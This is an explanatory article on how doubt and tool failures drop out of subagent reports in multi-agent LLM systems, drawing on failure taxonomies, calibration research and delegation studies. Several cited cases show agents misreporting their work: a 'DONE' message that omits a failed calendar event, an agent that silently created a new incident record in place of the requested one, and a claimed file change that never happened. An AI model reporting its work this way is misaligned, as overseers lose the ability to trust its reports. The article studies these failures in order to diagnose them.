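# How doubt and failure get lost between agents in orchestrator systems

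## How orchestrator systems divide and return work

An orchestrator system is a group of AI agents in which one agent hands out parts of a task to the others and assembles what they send back. The agents run on large language models, which by themselves can only produce text. Developers turn a model into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, and letting it work in a loop. The model requests an action, the software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then chooses its next action. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives much the same definition in its engineering post *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025).

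An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task among other agents, called subagents. In Anthropic's research product, the orchestrator reads the person's question, plans an approach and starts several subagents, which search the web at the same time. It then reads their findings and either starts more subagents or stops. A last agent adds citations, and the person receives a finished answer.

That person usually sees only the answer. If a subagent was unsure of its finding or could not open a page it needed, the person finds out only if that information is passed on at every step in between.

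### Why subagents work apart

The main attraction of the design is that each agent has its own context. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines context as the tokens (words and pieces of words) that go into a model when it generates text. Each search result and log file an agent opens takes up space in its context. That space is limited, and models tend to perform worse as it fills, an effect that *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls context rot. Anthropic's guide to Claude Code, a coding agent, therefore recommends a subagent for any side task that would flood the main conversation with material nobody will need again. The subagent reads the material in its own context and returns a summary.

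*Anthropic Context Engineering*, a set of notes on the company's posts, puts a subagent's reading at tens of thousands of tokens and its summary at 1,000 to 2,000, so something like a few percent comes back. Anthropic reported that a Claude Opus 4 orchestrator with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on its own internal research test, though those models are now several generations old. It also found that token use explained 80% of the variation in scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, and that multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Much of the benefit seems to come from having more text read than one agent could hold, which means the orchestrator has to write about material it has not seen.

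### The brief and the report

In Feng and colleagues' formal account of delegation, the orchestrator creates a subagent by specifying a subgoal *g*, a selection of background material *C*, a set of tools *Ω* and a step budget *B*. The subagent works until it submits a result *o*, then terminates. The orchestrator bases its next decision on its own earlier decisions and the results so far. In this scheme, which they present as existing practice and set out to improve, the subagent passes only *o* back to the orchestrator, though it may have worked for dozens of steps.

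What a subagent returns depends a good deal on the instructions it receives. Anthropic found that a subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. When the orchestrator gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent researched the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The output format is especially important because a brief that asks for a figure and a short explanation gives the subagent no obvious place to put a caveat.

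According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, the manual for its agent-building software, an ordinary subagent starts without the orchestrator's conversation or tool results. The orchestrator passes it only a piece of text, the brief, and gets back only the subagent's final message, the report. A "fork" starts with a copy of the whole conversation, but its tool calls and their results still stay inside it.

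The software catches some failures. If an error in the connection to the model ends a subagent early, the software does not pass the error text to the orchestrator as a result, and recent versions mark the output as partial when a subagent reaches its turn limit. Neither safeguard applies when a web page fails to load. The software treats that failure as an ordinary tool result, so the orchestrator learns of it only if the subagent mentions it.

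Developers can keep the full record of a subagent's work, including tool outputs and errors, because messages from inside a subagent carry an identifier that lets an application follow and log them. When users complained that Anthropic's agents were missing obvious information, its engineers could not tell whether the cause was bad queries, poor sources or failing tools until they added full tracing. The orchestrator had only the subagents' reports, so it could not find the cause this way.

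Other systems replace the free-form report with a document that has a set structure. In *MarkovSim* (2026), a system for running engineering simulations, agents pass on only these documents, not their internal messages. A planning agent starts from a problem specification that an engineer has approved. An execution agent then starts from the approved plan, without the specification. The engineer reviews both documents, a step most research systems lack. Still, an uncertainty about the specification can reach the execution agent only if someone has written it into the plan.

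### Doubt and unreported failure

Suppose someone asks how much four countries pay a household toward a heat pump. The orchestrator starts four subagents, one per country. Three of them find the current government page. The fourth requests the ministry's page twice and gets an error both times. It then finds a trade magazine article from three years earlier that gives the maximum as €9,000, and it returns a fluent paragraph saying that households can claim up to that amount and that the installer files the application. The ministry has since cut the maximum to €6,000. The paragraph reads just like the other three, and the orchestrator puts all four figures in a table.

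The case is invented, but parts of it resemble real problems. Human testers at Anthropic noticed that the company's early agents consistently chose content farms (sites written to rank well in search engines) over more authoritative sources such as academic papers. Adding advice on source quality to the agents' instructions helped.

The fourth paragraph may leave out two things that are easy to confuse, doubt and failure. Doubt is the subagent's uncertainty about its result, stated or not. The term implies no feeling, and doubt can show up simply as different answers when someone repeats the question. An unreported failure is a step that went wrong and does not appear in the report, like the ministry page that would not load. A subagent can have doubt when nothing has failed, for instance when two current government pages disagree, and it can fail without doubt if the magazine article is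 so clear that the model treats the figure as settled. A person or a program can look up a failure in the record, but doubt has to be estimated.

Either can drop out at four hand-offs, the points where one party's output becomes another's input.

1. From the record to the report. The fourth subagent's record contains two error messages and the date of the article. Its paragraph contains neither.
2. From the report to later summaries. Agents on long tasks often condense finished work to save room, and a remark like "figure from an old trade article" is the kind of detail a summary sheds.
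3. From the report to the orchestrator. A caveat can arrive intact and have no effect, because the orchestrator gives the old figure the same weight as the other three.
4. From the orchestrator to the person. The orchestrator may have taken account of the caveat while working and still print a clean table. Anthropic warns developers that the orchestrator may summarize a subagent's report in its own response, and that they must ask for the exact text if they want it.

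Researchers have begun to name parts of this problem. *Vanishing uncertainty* means that an uncertainty signal weakens between the agent that produces it and the agent that uses it. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) takes its title from the way a shaky decision can become a clean output that later agents trust too much. *LProp* (2026), a paper on passing uncertainty between an agent's steps, describes how later steps may treat a tentative judgment as a reliable premise.

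Anthropic compares passing results through an orchestrator to the game of telephone, and suggests that subagents save some kinds of work to files and send back a reference. That protects the text from rewording, but it would not have helped in the heat pump case, because the fourth subagent had already left the error out of its paragraph.

### Uncertainty absorption

Human organizations had this problem before orchestrator systems did. March and Simon (1993) called it uncertainty absorption in *Organizations*, a study of how organizations make decisions, first published in 1958. Someone draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on the conclusion instead of the evidence. For example, a loan officer goes through a borrower's accounts and sends head office a rating. This is useful because head office can act on the rating quickly, but it cannot check the rating without the accounts, so it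 has to decide how far to trust the officer.

The parallel with a subagent's report is close, and writers on orchestration draw on the same literature. Feng and colleagues open their paper by citing March and Simon on why people form organizations. *60 Years of March and Simon's Organizations* (2019) counted more than 29,000 citations to the book, but few later scholars have tried to test its propositions against data. Uncertainty absorption is therefore better taken as a description of a recognizable pattern than as a measured effect.

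The comparison also makes orchestrator systems look a little better than they are. Head office can phone the loan officer, who remembers the case and has a reputation to protect. A subagent often stops running for good once it delivers its report. Some software, including Anthropic's, lets a developer resume a finished subagent and ask it more questions, but someone first has to suspect that there is something to ask about.

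### Measuring a model's uncertainty

If doubt is to travel with a result, someone has to be able to measure it, and the measure has to mean something. The standard test is calibration, the match between confidence and how often the answer is right. A calibrated agent satisfies

P(correct | confidence = *p*) = *p*

for every level *p*, so that of all the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% turn out to be correct. A common summary is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort answers into bands by confidence, take the gap in each band between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, weighting each band by its number of answers. An agent that gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 70 of them right has an error of 20 percentage points.

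An orchestrator needs to know which reports to check, and a subagent's confidence scores can be well calibrated without helping it decide. If a subagent is right 70% of the time and gives every report 70% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't show which 30% are wrong.

There are three common ways to get a confidence figure from a language model. The first uses token probabilities. The model assigns a probability to every candidate token before producing each one, and low probabilities for the tokens in an answer suggest uncertainty. Some commercial services withhold these probabilities, and the method mixes doubt about the fact with doubt about how to phrase it.

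Another is stated confidence, where the developer asks the model how sure it is, in words or as a percentage. This takes little extra compute and works with any model. But the reply is also generated text, so it may reflect how people usually write about such things more than the model's actual chance of being right.

The last method runs the same question several times and checks how far the answers agree. One version, semantic entropy, groups the answers by meaning and computes −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is each group's share of the answers. Ten matching answers score 0, a seven-to-three split scores 0.61 and ten different answers score 2.3. The drawback is the extra computation.

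In the heat-pump case, all three scores could be reassuring. The article is clear, so the tokens are probable, the model has little reason to state low confidence, and ten readings of the same page give €9,000 ten times. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey with its own experiments, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that noisy tools and changing environments add uncertainty that introspection on the model cannot estimate. For this error, the two failed page loads in the record are better evidence than any of the scores.

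Long runs cause a separate problem. Lin and colleagues show that an agent's confidence can be calibrated at each step but badly off for the run as a whole. If a run has ten steps, each with a true 90% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, all ten steps succeed about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). The figure is 90% if one shared cause produces every error, and zero if no two errors ever occur in the same run. The step-by-step confidences are identical in all three cases, so they can't be used to tell which case applies.

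Oh, Park and colleagues observe in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* that research on model uncertainty still centers on answering single questions, so most of the methods come from an easier setting than agent work. Lin and colleagues found almost no work on agents from before 2024 among the 120 papers at the core of their survey. They also followed four models over runs of up to 50 steps and found that the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to attach a percentage to each report, though the experiments covered only a handful of configurations. Averaging over all stages of a run could also hide overconfidence that appeared only late, which is when a subagent writes its report.

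## What studies of failed runs have counted

Confidence scores are hard to trust over a long run, so some researchers instead collect failed runs, read the records and count the mistakes. The records contain the messages the agents exchanged, so they should also show where a warning was lost. But we can learn less about lost doubt from the resulting percentages than their precision suggests, partly because of what they measure and partly because of how the researchers sorted the cases.

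### Fourteen ways to fail

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) introduced the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which several later studies build on, in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* Six experts read the records of 150 runs from five open-source systems, in which agents wrote programs or solved mathematics problems. The records averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each expert spent over 20 hours on them. The team used grounded theory, a method in which researchers start without hypotheses, label what they see and revise the labels until new material needs no new ones.

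They then checked whether different people would apply the labels in the same way. Three annotators independently labelled five randomly chosen runs, discussed their disagreements, rewrote the definitions and moved on to the next five, for three rounds in all. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the share of judgments on which two annotators agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa averaged 0.88 in the final rounds, which is high. But it comes from 15 runs, not 150, and from people who had spent about ten hours settling their differences. On two systems that had played no part in developing the taxonomy, agreement was 0.79.

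Reading every run by hand would have taken too long, so the team used OpenAI's o1 to label them, giving it the definitions and some examples that the experts had labelled. Its labels matched the experts' on 94% of judgments, for a kappa of 0.77. Kappa is lower because it corrects for chance agreement, which would be about 74% here since most failures are absent from most runs. The model's recall was also 0.77, so it missed roughly one in four of the labels the experts had assigned. The team then applied it to 1,642 runs from seven systems.

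MAST groups 14 failure modes under system design, misalignment between agents, and verification. Four of the misalignment modes are the most relevant to how doubt gets lost between agents.

| Mode | What the agent does | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fail to ask for clarification | Goes ahead on unclear or incomplete data without requesting more | 6.8% |
| Information withholding | Has information that could affect another agent's decision and does not pass it on | 0.85% |
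| Ignored other agent's input | Disregards what another agent has told it, or gives it too little weight | 1.9% |
| Reasoning-action mismatch | Acts differently from what its own reasoning concluded | 13.2% |

In the heat pump case, the subagent left two page errors out of its report, which would count as withholding information. If it had included a caveat and the orchestrator had left that out of the table, the failure would count as ignored input. Both kinds of failure seem to be rare.

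### What the percentages measure

The percentages in the paper's main figure appear to be shares of all the faults recorded, although the caption describes them as the prevalence of each mode in 1,642 runs. The 14 percentages add up to 100.05%, as shares of one total would after rounding. Percentages of runs could add up to more than that, because a single run can have several faults. The figure of under 1% for withheld information therefore doesn't show that fewer than one run in a hundred involved it.

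An appendix gives counts for 400 of the 1,642 runs, the ones that used open-weight models. Step repetition (redoing finished work) occurs in 327 of them, which is already 19.9% of all the runs, yet its published share is 15.7%. Unless the figure covers fewer runs than its caption states, the percentages must be shares of all the labels assigned. Cemri and colleagues never give the denominator.

The 400 open-weight runs averaged 4.7 labels each, and a mathematics system running on GPT-4o averaged between 2.2 and 3.1, depending on the test. At two to five labels per run, 0.85% of labels would be roughly 2% to 4% of runs. That may be too high, since the annotator found withheld information in only two of the 400 open-weight runs. At such rates, the 15 runs used to calculate the agreement score probably contained at most one case, so the score of 0.88 is not much evidence that people can recognize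 this failure mode reliably.

Cemri and colleagues also list information withholding among the most damaging failure modes because it appears almost exclusively in failed runs. The evidence for this is thin. In ChatDev, a system that imitates a software company, the mode occurs in no successful runs and 5% of failed ones. In MetaGPT, a similar system, the figures are zero and 5.6%. These percentages match one in 20 and one in 18, so each probably represents a single failed run.

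### The phone agent and the supervisor

The paper's example of withheld information comes from AppWorld, a test environment that imitates everyday services such as email and a music player. Cemri and colleagues built a system for it in which a supervisor, the orchestrator, directs one subagent per service. The supervisor has the task and the user's login details, while each subagent has the documentation for its own service.

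The phone agent has to log in to do its part, and the phone service accepts usernames only in a particular format. The phone agent does not tell the supervisor about the format, and the supervisor does not ask. The login fails, and the agents try again, still without discussing the format. After several failed logins, the whole task fails.

Each agent had half of what the login required, and one sentence from either would have been enough. The subagents even had instructions to ask the supervisor for clarification whenever they needed it. The annotators labeled the case information withholding, though the supervisor's silence fits the definition of failing to ask for clarification just as well.

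This failure was also easy to spot because the login kept breaking. If a subagent reports a subsidy figure that is three years out of date, no error appears.

### Lost doubt under other labels

Annotators can label only what the record shows. If a model was nearly evenly split between two figures and wrote down only one, the text contains no sign of the other. MAST counts therefore leave out any doubt the model didn't write down.

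Even when an agent states its doubt, the failure can be counted under a label that doesn't mention doubt. Cemri and colleagues print an example for most of their failure modes, and several read like cases of lost doubt or unreported failure. In one, an agent correctly states three times that a problem about gift ribbon cannot be solved because information is missing, and each time the other agent tells it to keep going. The stated doubt had no effect, and Cemri and colleagues count the case under "unaware of termination conditions", a mode with 12.4% of all labels.

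Other examples come from HyperAgent, a software repair system in which a planner directs specialized subagents. One subagent warned that its test output was "just an example", and the planner thanked it for running the test and providing the results. That run is labeled as disobeying a role and withholding information, neither of which describes the ignored warning. Another subagent said it had successfully changed a file, but the change was missing when a test ran. That failure is labeled premature termination.

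Withholding and reasoning-action mismatch are also hard to tell apart. In two HyperAgent runs, a subagent that was searching the code worked out a fix but sent the planner only code snippets. One run was labeled withholding and the other reasoning-action mismatch. Some of the 13.2% counted as mismatch is therefore withheld information, but finding out how much would require going back to the records. Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that missing information can look the same whether one agent withheld it, another ignored it or it dropped out of the context.

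Later work has the same sorting problem. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) includes a pipeline whose later stages settled on a confident probability without checking that the evidence from earlier stages had any substance. This is a good example of vanishing uncertainty, but the study classifies it under MAST's group for inadequate output checking.

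MAST's mix of systems also differs from the research systems that Anthropic and others describe. Only AppWorld and Magentic-One, a general-purpose agent system, have a star shape, with one central agent directing the rest, and together they supply 225 of the 1,642 runs. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), a taxonomy for agents that hold private information and act for different parties, step repetition, conversation reset and loss of conversation history depend on a shared process and do not arise when each agent has its own context. These three modes account for 20.7% of MAST's labels. The paper's claim seems too strong for step repetition, since Anthropic's subagents duplicated each other's searches from separate contexts. But the shares would surely be different in a system of isolated subagents.

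### One puzzle, two agents

The models in MAST, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and CodeLlama, are now outdated. Two studies from 2026 include newer models. A third 2026 study mostly covers runs by the same older models, but it tracks what happened to each error.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, measured what two agents lose by having to talk to each other. They generated 32 kinds of puzzle, such as mazes, family trees and scheduling problems, and split each one so that neither half was enough to solve it. The tax is

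tax = *s*(solo) − *s*(pair)

where *s*(solo) is a model's average score with the whole puzzle and *s*(pair) is the average for two copies of the model that each see one half and exchange messages. They tested 11 models from seven providers, with 50 runs for each combination of model, puzzle and setting.

On average, the pairs lost 28% of the solo score. The weakest models lost about half, and the loss shrank as models became more capable. On constraint puzzles such as scheduling, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did better in pairs than alone. When one agent received both halves in the same partial form, it still reached 93% to 99% of its full-puzzle score, so most of the loss arose in the conversation and little of it came from limits in reasoning ability.

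To find out where, the researchers collected 700 descriptions of failed conversations, grouped them into 16 themes and arranged the themes in four stages:

- Grounding: each claim traces back to something that one of the agents could see.
- Querying: at least one agent asks the other a specific factual question.
- Integration: the agents state the combined picture before they commit to an answer.
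- Re-derivation: the receiving agent reworks the answer before the conversation ends.

A model then judged whether each stage happened in each run. At least two stages were missing in 67% of the failed runs.

Grounding is the stage most closely related to lost doubt, and its themes cover 280 of the 700 descriptions. In one run, two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 each had part of a street map. The second agent wrote out a combined map before the first had described anything that could be placed on a grid, so it was guessing how the two maps lined up. It swapped rows and columns and so listed walls where none existed, but it wrote "I see walls at", as if it had observed them. The first agent corrected some coordinates but never questioned the walls, and the two agreed on a route based on them.

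Querying was the only stage that failed in 13.9% of failed runs, a higher share than for any other stage. In a logic puzzle, two copies of GPT-4o-mini spent seven turns announcing clues, but neither asked the other for a missing fact, and they got one of 12 entries right. The phone login involved the same failure to ask, but in the puzzle nothing in the conversation signalled an error.

The stage labels are less reliable than the scores. Four experts who re-annotated 100 runs agreed only moderately on grounding (a multi-annotator kappa of 0.40), because spotting every invented value in a long transcript is difficult. The setting is also easier than a typical orchestrator system, because the two agents are equals and can exchange up to 50 rounds of messages, whereas an ordinary subagent receives one brief and sends one report. Puzzles with a computable answer are also very different from open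 research, and Sun and colleagues say they have not tested groups of three or more agents.

### Delegation inside a simulated company

*Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a setting closer to office work, a simulated company with 11 agents in six departments. Each agent has access to its own department's systems and can delegate to others. The benchmark's 300 tasks include handling incidents, updating personnel cases and deciding whether a request complies with policy. For tasks that change company records, three models vote on whether each agent did its part, using the log of its actions and the changes in the databases. Agents therefore get no credit for reporting work they did not do.

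DeepSeek-V4-Pro did best of the 12 models, completing 62% of tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 53% and GPT-5.4 completed 42%. Individual agents often did better than the system as a whole, and with the strongest models they passed more than 80% of their own parts on average. On multi-stage workflow tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 78% of the stages but only 50% of the tasks.

Yu and colleagues trace much of the difference to delegation. Sometimes the first agent never hands over a step that another role should do. Sometimes it delegates too early, as when it asks a testing agent to edit a file on a code branch that does not exist yet. Sometimes it leaves out what the other agent needs. In one case, an agent asked a specialist to work on an article without supplying the text. The specialist's request for the text reached the first agent, which ended the process without replying. Yu and colleagues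 did not count these cases, so their relative frequency is unknown.

Two other cases show failures that were lost when an agent reported its results. In the first, an agent had to send an email, create a calendar event and pass on an update to a knowledge article. It sent the email, but when creating the event it gave an email address where the system expected a calendar name, and got an error that no such calendar existed. It carried on without retrying. Its final message began with "DONE", listed the email and the article, and omitted the calendar event. Someone reading only that message would have had to check it against the original request to notice the omission.

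In the second case, the task was to update an existing incident, INC_051. The agent searched for it with a tool that expected a different kind of number, found nothing, concluded that the incident did not exist and created a new one, INC_101. Other agents then attached their work to the new incident. In a list of completed work, the final message noted in brackets that the incident was "originally requested as INC_051". A reader could easily take this for a change of label and miss the failure.

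Agents in this benchmark do sometimes report failures. One final message has an "UNDONE" entry for an email that the system refused to send. That refusal stopped the agent, whereas in the calendar case the agent worked past the error. Two runs are not enough to establish a pattern, but it would make sense if agents mention failures that end their work more often than ones they get around.

### Errors in runs that succeeded

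Most research on failed runs looks for the step that caused the failure. *MASIF* (Huang, Narechania and Sinha, 2026) looks instead for implicit failures, which are local errors that do not by themselves decide the outcome. These matter here because an agent may correct such an error, work around it or pass it on, and the final result does not show which happened.

The researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro annotate 1,828 runs, of which 1,048 came from MAST's collection. Gemini found implicit failures in 140 of 258 successful runs (54.3%) and in 1,181 of 1,570 failed ones (75.2%). The most common type, at 24.5%, was a failed tool call, such as one that timed out or returned unusable output. The ministry page that would not load is an example of this type.

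Huang and colleagues then sorted the 3,044 implicit failures by what happened next. The agent that made the error corrected it in 20.3% of cases and worked around it in 14.3%. An orchestrator stepped in for 9.8%, and another agent made the repair in 1.4%. In 17.6%, nobody repaired the error and later steps carried it forward. The remaining 36.6% were trivial, such as automatic retries and abandoned actions. Errors spread unrepaired more often than an orchestrator or another agent fixed them, although some of the systems have no real orchestrator to step in.

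In successful runs, 51 of 225 implicit failures (23%) spread unrepaired, compared with 17% in failed runs. A correct final answer is therefore weak evidence that the claims behind it were sound, and a developer who reads only failed runs will miss these cases.

The model's annotations probably miss some cases of lost doubt. Two people who checked 45 runs both kept 64 of the 73 annotations they reviewed, but they also found 21 implicit failures that the model had missed. The missed and disputed cases often depended on evidence far apart in the record, as a lost caveat does when it appears in an early message and is missing from a late one.

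Huang and colleagues also tested whether repairing these errors would change the outcome. They restored a run to the moment of the error, replaced the faulty step with a correction by Gemini 3.1 Pro and let the run continue. As a control, they replayed the same run with the original step. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, the repair raised the share of failed runs that ended in success from 1% to 47% for MetaGPT, and two other systems also had large gains. For the two systems that did web research and general assistant tasks, the changes were +4.9 and −3.7 points, neither distinguishable from zero. The large gains are hard to interpret because a strong model that rewrites one step in answering a short question may simply supply the answer. The results offer little support for the idea that fixing single errors would rescue a long research run.

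### Whether a better protocol would help

Cemri and colleagues argue that a better communication protocol is often not enough to make agents tell each other what matters. Standards such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent standardize the format of messages between tools and agents from different providers. But the failures in their study occurred between agents in the same system that wrote to each other in ordinary language, so incompatible formats could not have been the cause. The phone agent, for example, could have described the username format in a sentence. In their view, agents are poor at working out what other agents need to know, and they will need better models or training as well as better messages.

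This is a good argument against expecting much from a standard message envelope. It is a weaker argument against rules about what a message must contain, such as a list of pages that did not load. The study did not test any such rule on its own. A table in its appendix lists remedies for misalignment between agents, including standard communication protocols and probabilistic confidence measures. With these measures, an agent would act only when its confidence was above a set level and would otherwise gather more information.

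Cemri and colleagues tested only changes to instructions and to the order in which agents work. In ChatDev, clearer roles raised the number of programs that met the requirements from 8 of 32 (25.0%) to 11 (34.4%), and a loop that ended only when a senior agent had confirmed that all reviews were satisfied raised it to 13 (40.6%). In a mathematics system, a new prompt raised accuracy from 84.75% to 89.75% with GPT-4. The prompt added a verification step and told the agent to answer "None" if a problem lacked the data to solve it. The "None" option gave the agent a limited way to express doubt, but the experiment tested all the prompt changes together, so the option's separate effect is unknown.

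Sun and colleagues came closer to testing rules about content. They added four clauses to the agents' instructions, one for each stage. An agent had to cite the source of every quantitative claim. If a claim had no source, the agent had to mark it as "assumed" and keep it out of the final answer. It had to ask its partner a specific question early and mark anything the partner could not answer as "unknown". It had to set out the combined facts before proposing an answer. The receiving agent had to rework the answer before either agent could end the conversation, and saying "I agree" did not count.

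Together the clauses recovered about 38% (±14 points) of the tax without any retraining. The average conversation shortened from 18.2 to 15.9 turns, though the total text grew by about 43%. So explicit rules can help a fair amount without any improvement in the models' social reasoning. But most of the tax remained, which fits Cemri and colleagues' phrase "often insufficient".

The researchers also dropped each clause in turn. Without the clause on sources and assumptions, recovery fell from 38% to 28%, a drop within the margin of error. Without the clause requiring the receiver to rework the answer, it fell to 10%. In these puzzles, labelling assumptions helped less than making the other agent check. An orchestrator can check this way only if it has the evidence, and in the usual design it has only the subagent's report.

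## What a subagent's report leaves out

Suppose two subagents look up heat pump subsidies in two different countries, and both report a maximum of €9,000. One took the figure from a current government page. The other found €9,000 on one page and €6,000 on another, had almost no reason to prefer either, and wrote down the first. The orchestrator has only the reports, so it cannot tell that the second subagent's figure is little better than a guess.

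### Different beliefs, identical reports

Shi, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* that this loss is inherent in how agents hand work to each other. Before an agent commits to an answer, search query or tool, the model may assign some probability to several options, but the hand-off contains only the one it chose. They call this a many-to-one projection, because many different probability distributions lead to the same output.

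Suppose the subagent gives probability *b* to €9,000 and 1 − *b* to €6,000. If it reports the likelier answer, it writes €9,000 whenever *b* is above one half. So *b* = 0.51 and *b* = 0.99 produce the same report, and nobody can recover *b* from it. Similarly, a search query does not show that the subagent was unsure what the person meant, and a retrieved passage does not show that the subagent doubted whether it had searched widely enough.

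Confidence laundering begins when a subagent leaves its doubt out of its output, and continues when the output's clean form makes the next agent trust it too much. A complete tool call looks ready to run, and a value in a structured field looks validated. The next agent uses the value as a premise and may end up more certain than the first agent was.

Shi and colleagues also distinguish passing uncertainty on from estimating it afresh. Uncertainty is passed on if some trace of it reaches the next agent in a usable form. An agent estimates it afresh if it sees only the finished output and has to work out how risky it is. An orchestrator might notice that €9,000 is far above the figures for neighboring countries and ask for a second look. That is sensible, but it does not recover the near-tie, and it will not happen if the wrong figure looks ordinary.

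Passing on doubt only helps with errors that the subagent at least half suspects. An orchestrator that makes its own fresh estimate, as is often necessary, can also catch errors the subagent didn't suspect. The subagent that relied on a three-year-old trade article had little doubt to pass on, because the article was clear, but the orchestrator would have caught the error by opening the ministry's current page.

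A theorem associated with the statistician David Blackwell puts the many-to-one argument in a more general form, which *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) applies to groups of language models. Let *s* be the truth, *d* the data an agent has seen and *g* a message. The message is a "garbling" of the data if someone could produce it from *d* alone, with no further look at *s*:

Pr(*g* | *s*) = Σ Pr(*g* | *d*) Pr(*d* | *s*), summed over all *d*

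Someone who has *d* can always do at least as well as someone who has only *g*, a message written from *d*, because the first person could write the message themselves and act on it. A subagent's report is a garbling of its record in this sense, and the orchestrator's final table is a garbling of the reports.

The theorem doesn't show that an orchestrator would do better with every subagent's full record. It guarantees only that the full record is at least as good as the report, and the two are equally good if the report contains everything relevant to the decision. The theorem also assumes a reader who can use any amount of data, while a language model tends to do worse as its context fills.

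The many-to-one argument also doesn't apply equally to every hand-off. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* is a position paper with small experiments, which mostly test a remedy that attaches some of the model's internal state to the hand-off. Its argument is most convincing for tool calls, because their fixed fields leave no place to express doubt. A report is ordinary text, so the second subagent could have written that two pages disagreed. If it didn't, the cause is its instructions or the model's tendencies.

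Some systems leave little room for a caveat. In *Hermes* (2026), a system in which agents delegate reasoning tasks over several rounds, the delegating agent sees only compact reports from its subagents. When it has finished delegating, its prompt limits it to at most two concise lines and a final answer. A caveat would fit in that space, but the prompt doesn't include an instruction to add one.

### What a missing doubt costs

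How much a subagent's lost doubt matters depends on what the orchestrator could have done with it. Suppose half of all reports have a 49% chance of being wrong and the other half have a 1% chance. Checking a report costs 1 cent and always fixes any error, while an uncaught error costs 10 cents. Only the ratio of the two costs matters.

| Policy | Checking | Missed errors | Average cost per report |
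|---|---|---|---|
| Trust every report | 0 | 0.25 × 10 = 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Check every report | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Check only the doubtful half | 0.50 | 0.5 × 0.01 × 10 = 0.05 | 0.55 |

An orchestrator that can't tell the two halves apart faces a 25% chance of error on every report, and its best option is to check them all. If subagents included their doubts in each report, the cost would fall from 1.00 to 0.55, even though the subagents would be no more accurate.

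A report is worth checking when its chance of being wrong exceeds the cost of a check divided by the cost of a missed error, a ratio that is 10% here. Knowing a subagent's doubts helps only if it moves some reports across that threshold. If a check cost less than 0.1, even the solid reports would be worth checking, and if it cost more than 4.9, even the shaky ones would not be. Between those two costs, knowing which reports are shaky saves something. It saves the most, 1.20 per report, when a check costs 2.50, because an orchestrator without the doubts would then do equally badly whether it checked everything or nothing.

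The example optimistically assumes that subagents mark every doubtful report. Suppose they put warnings on 70% of the doubtful reports and on none of the solid ones. If the orchestrator checks only the reports with warnings, its expected loss is about 1.14, which is more than if it checks everything. Even with no false alarms, the warnings have to cover at least 77% of the doubtful reports before it makes sense to skip the rest. A few missing warnings can therefore make the others useless for deciding which reports to skip.

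*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni, 2026) analyzes a related problem in which disagreement among workers signals doubt. It uses an exact calculation, without running any language models. Nine workers vote on a yes-or-no question, and a verifier that errs 2% of the time can check some of the results. The workers normally err 20% of the time, but in 10% of cases they share a failure, such as a flawed source, and err much more often.

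If the workers are wrong 80% of the time during a shared failure, checking the close votes leaves 7.93% of verdicts wrong, compared with 9.06% for the same expected number of random checks. At 90%, random checks do better, leaving 9.41% wrong compared with 9.98% for close votes, because workers who share a bad source agree with one another and their worst mistakes look like decisive results. A rule that ranks checks by how much error each should remove beats both, at 6.73%, but using it requires an estimate of how often shared failures occur. An orchestrator would face this problem if four subagents all found the same trade article.

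Krishnamaneni's calculation also shows that groups of workers can preserve the overall majority by passing up their vote counts. Suppose two groups of three each vote 2–1 for €9,000, and a third group votes 3–0 for €6,000. If each group reports only its winner, €9,000 wins by two groups to one, but if they report their counts, €6,000 wins by five votes to four. The uncertainty the groups dropped would have changed the answer here, and reporting it takes only two numbers per group.

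### Whether hedging words carry doubt

A subagent's report usually includes no vote count, so its doubt would normally appear in a phrase such as "probably" or "it appears that". Research on how models use such phrases suggests that readers learn little from which one a model chooses.

The most direct test comes from Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* They ran 13 models on 11 sets of questions and told each model to be succinct and to use at most one hedging phrase per sentence when uncertain. They required only that each model use these phrases consistently, so a model could use "perhaps" for things it was almost sure of. Earlier studies had asked whether models use the phrases the way people do.

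To estimate the model's confidence in a sentence *s*, they had it answer the question *K* more times and counted how many of the new answers contradicted the sentence:

conf(*s*) = 1 − (contradicting answers) / *K*

They then averaged this confidence over all sentences containing a given phrase. If "it is likely" appeared in 50 sentences with an average confidence of 0.7, the phrase meant 0.7 for that model on that set of questions. Sentences with no hedge formed their own category.

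Within one set of questions, a phrase's average confidence predicted the confidence of new sentences fairly well, with a typical error of 0.08 to 0.16 depending on the model. On a different set of questions, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. The averages for different phrases were also close together. Their standard deviation within a set of questions was only 8% to 29% of their mean, so the differences between phrases were about as small as the error from applying a phrase's average to a new task. This makes it hard for an orchestrator to compare "probably" from one subagent with "possibly" from another working on a different topic.

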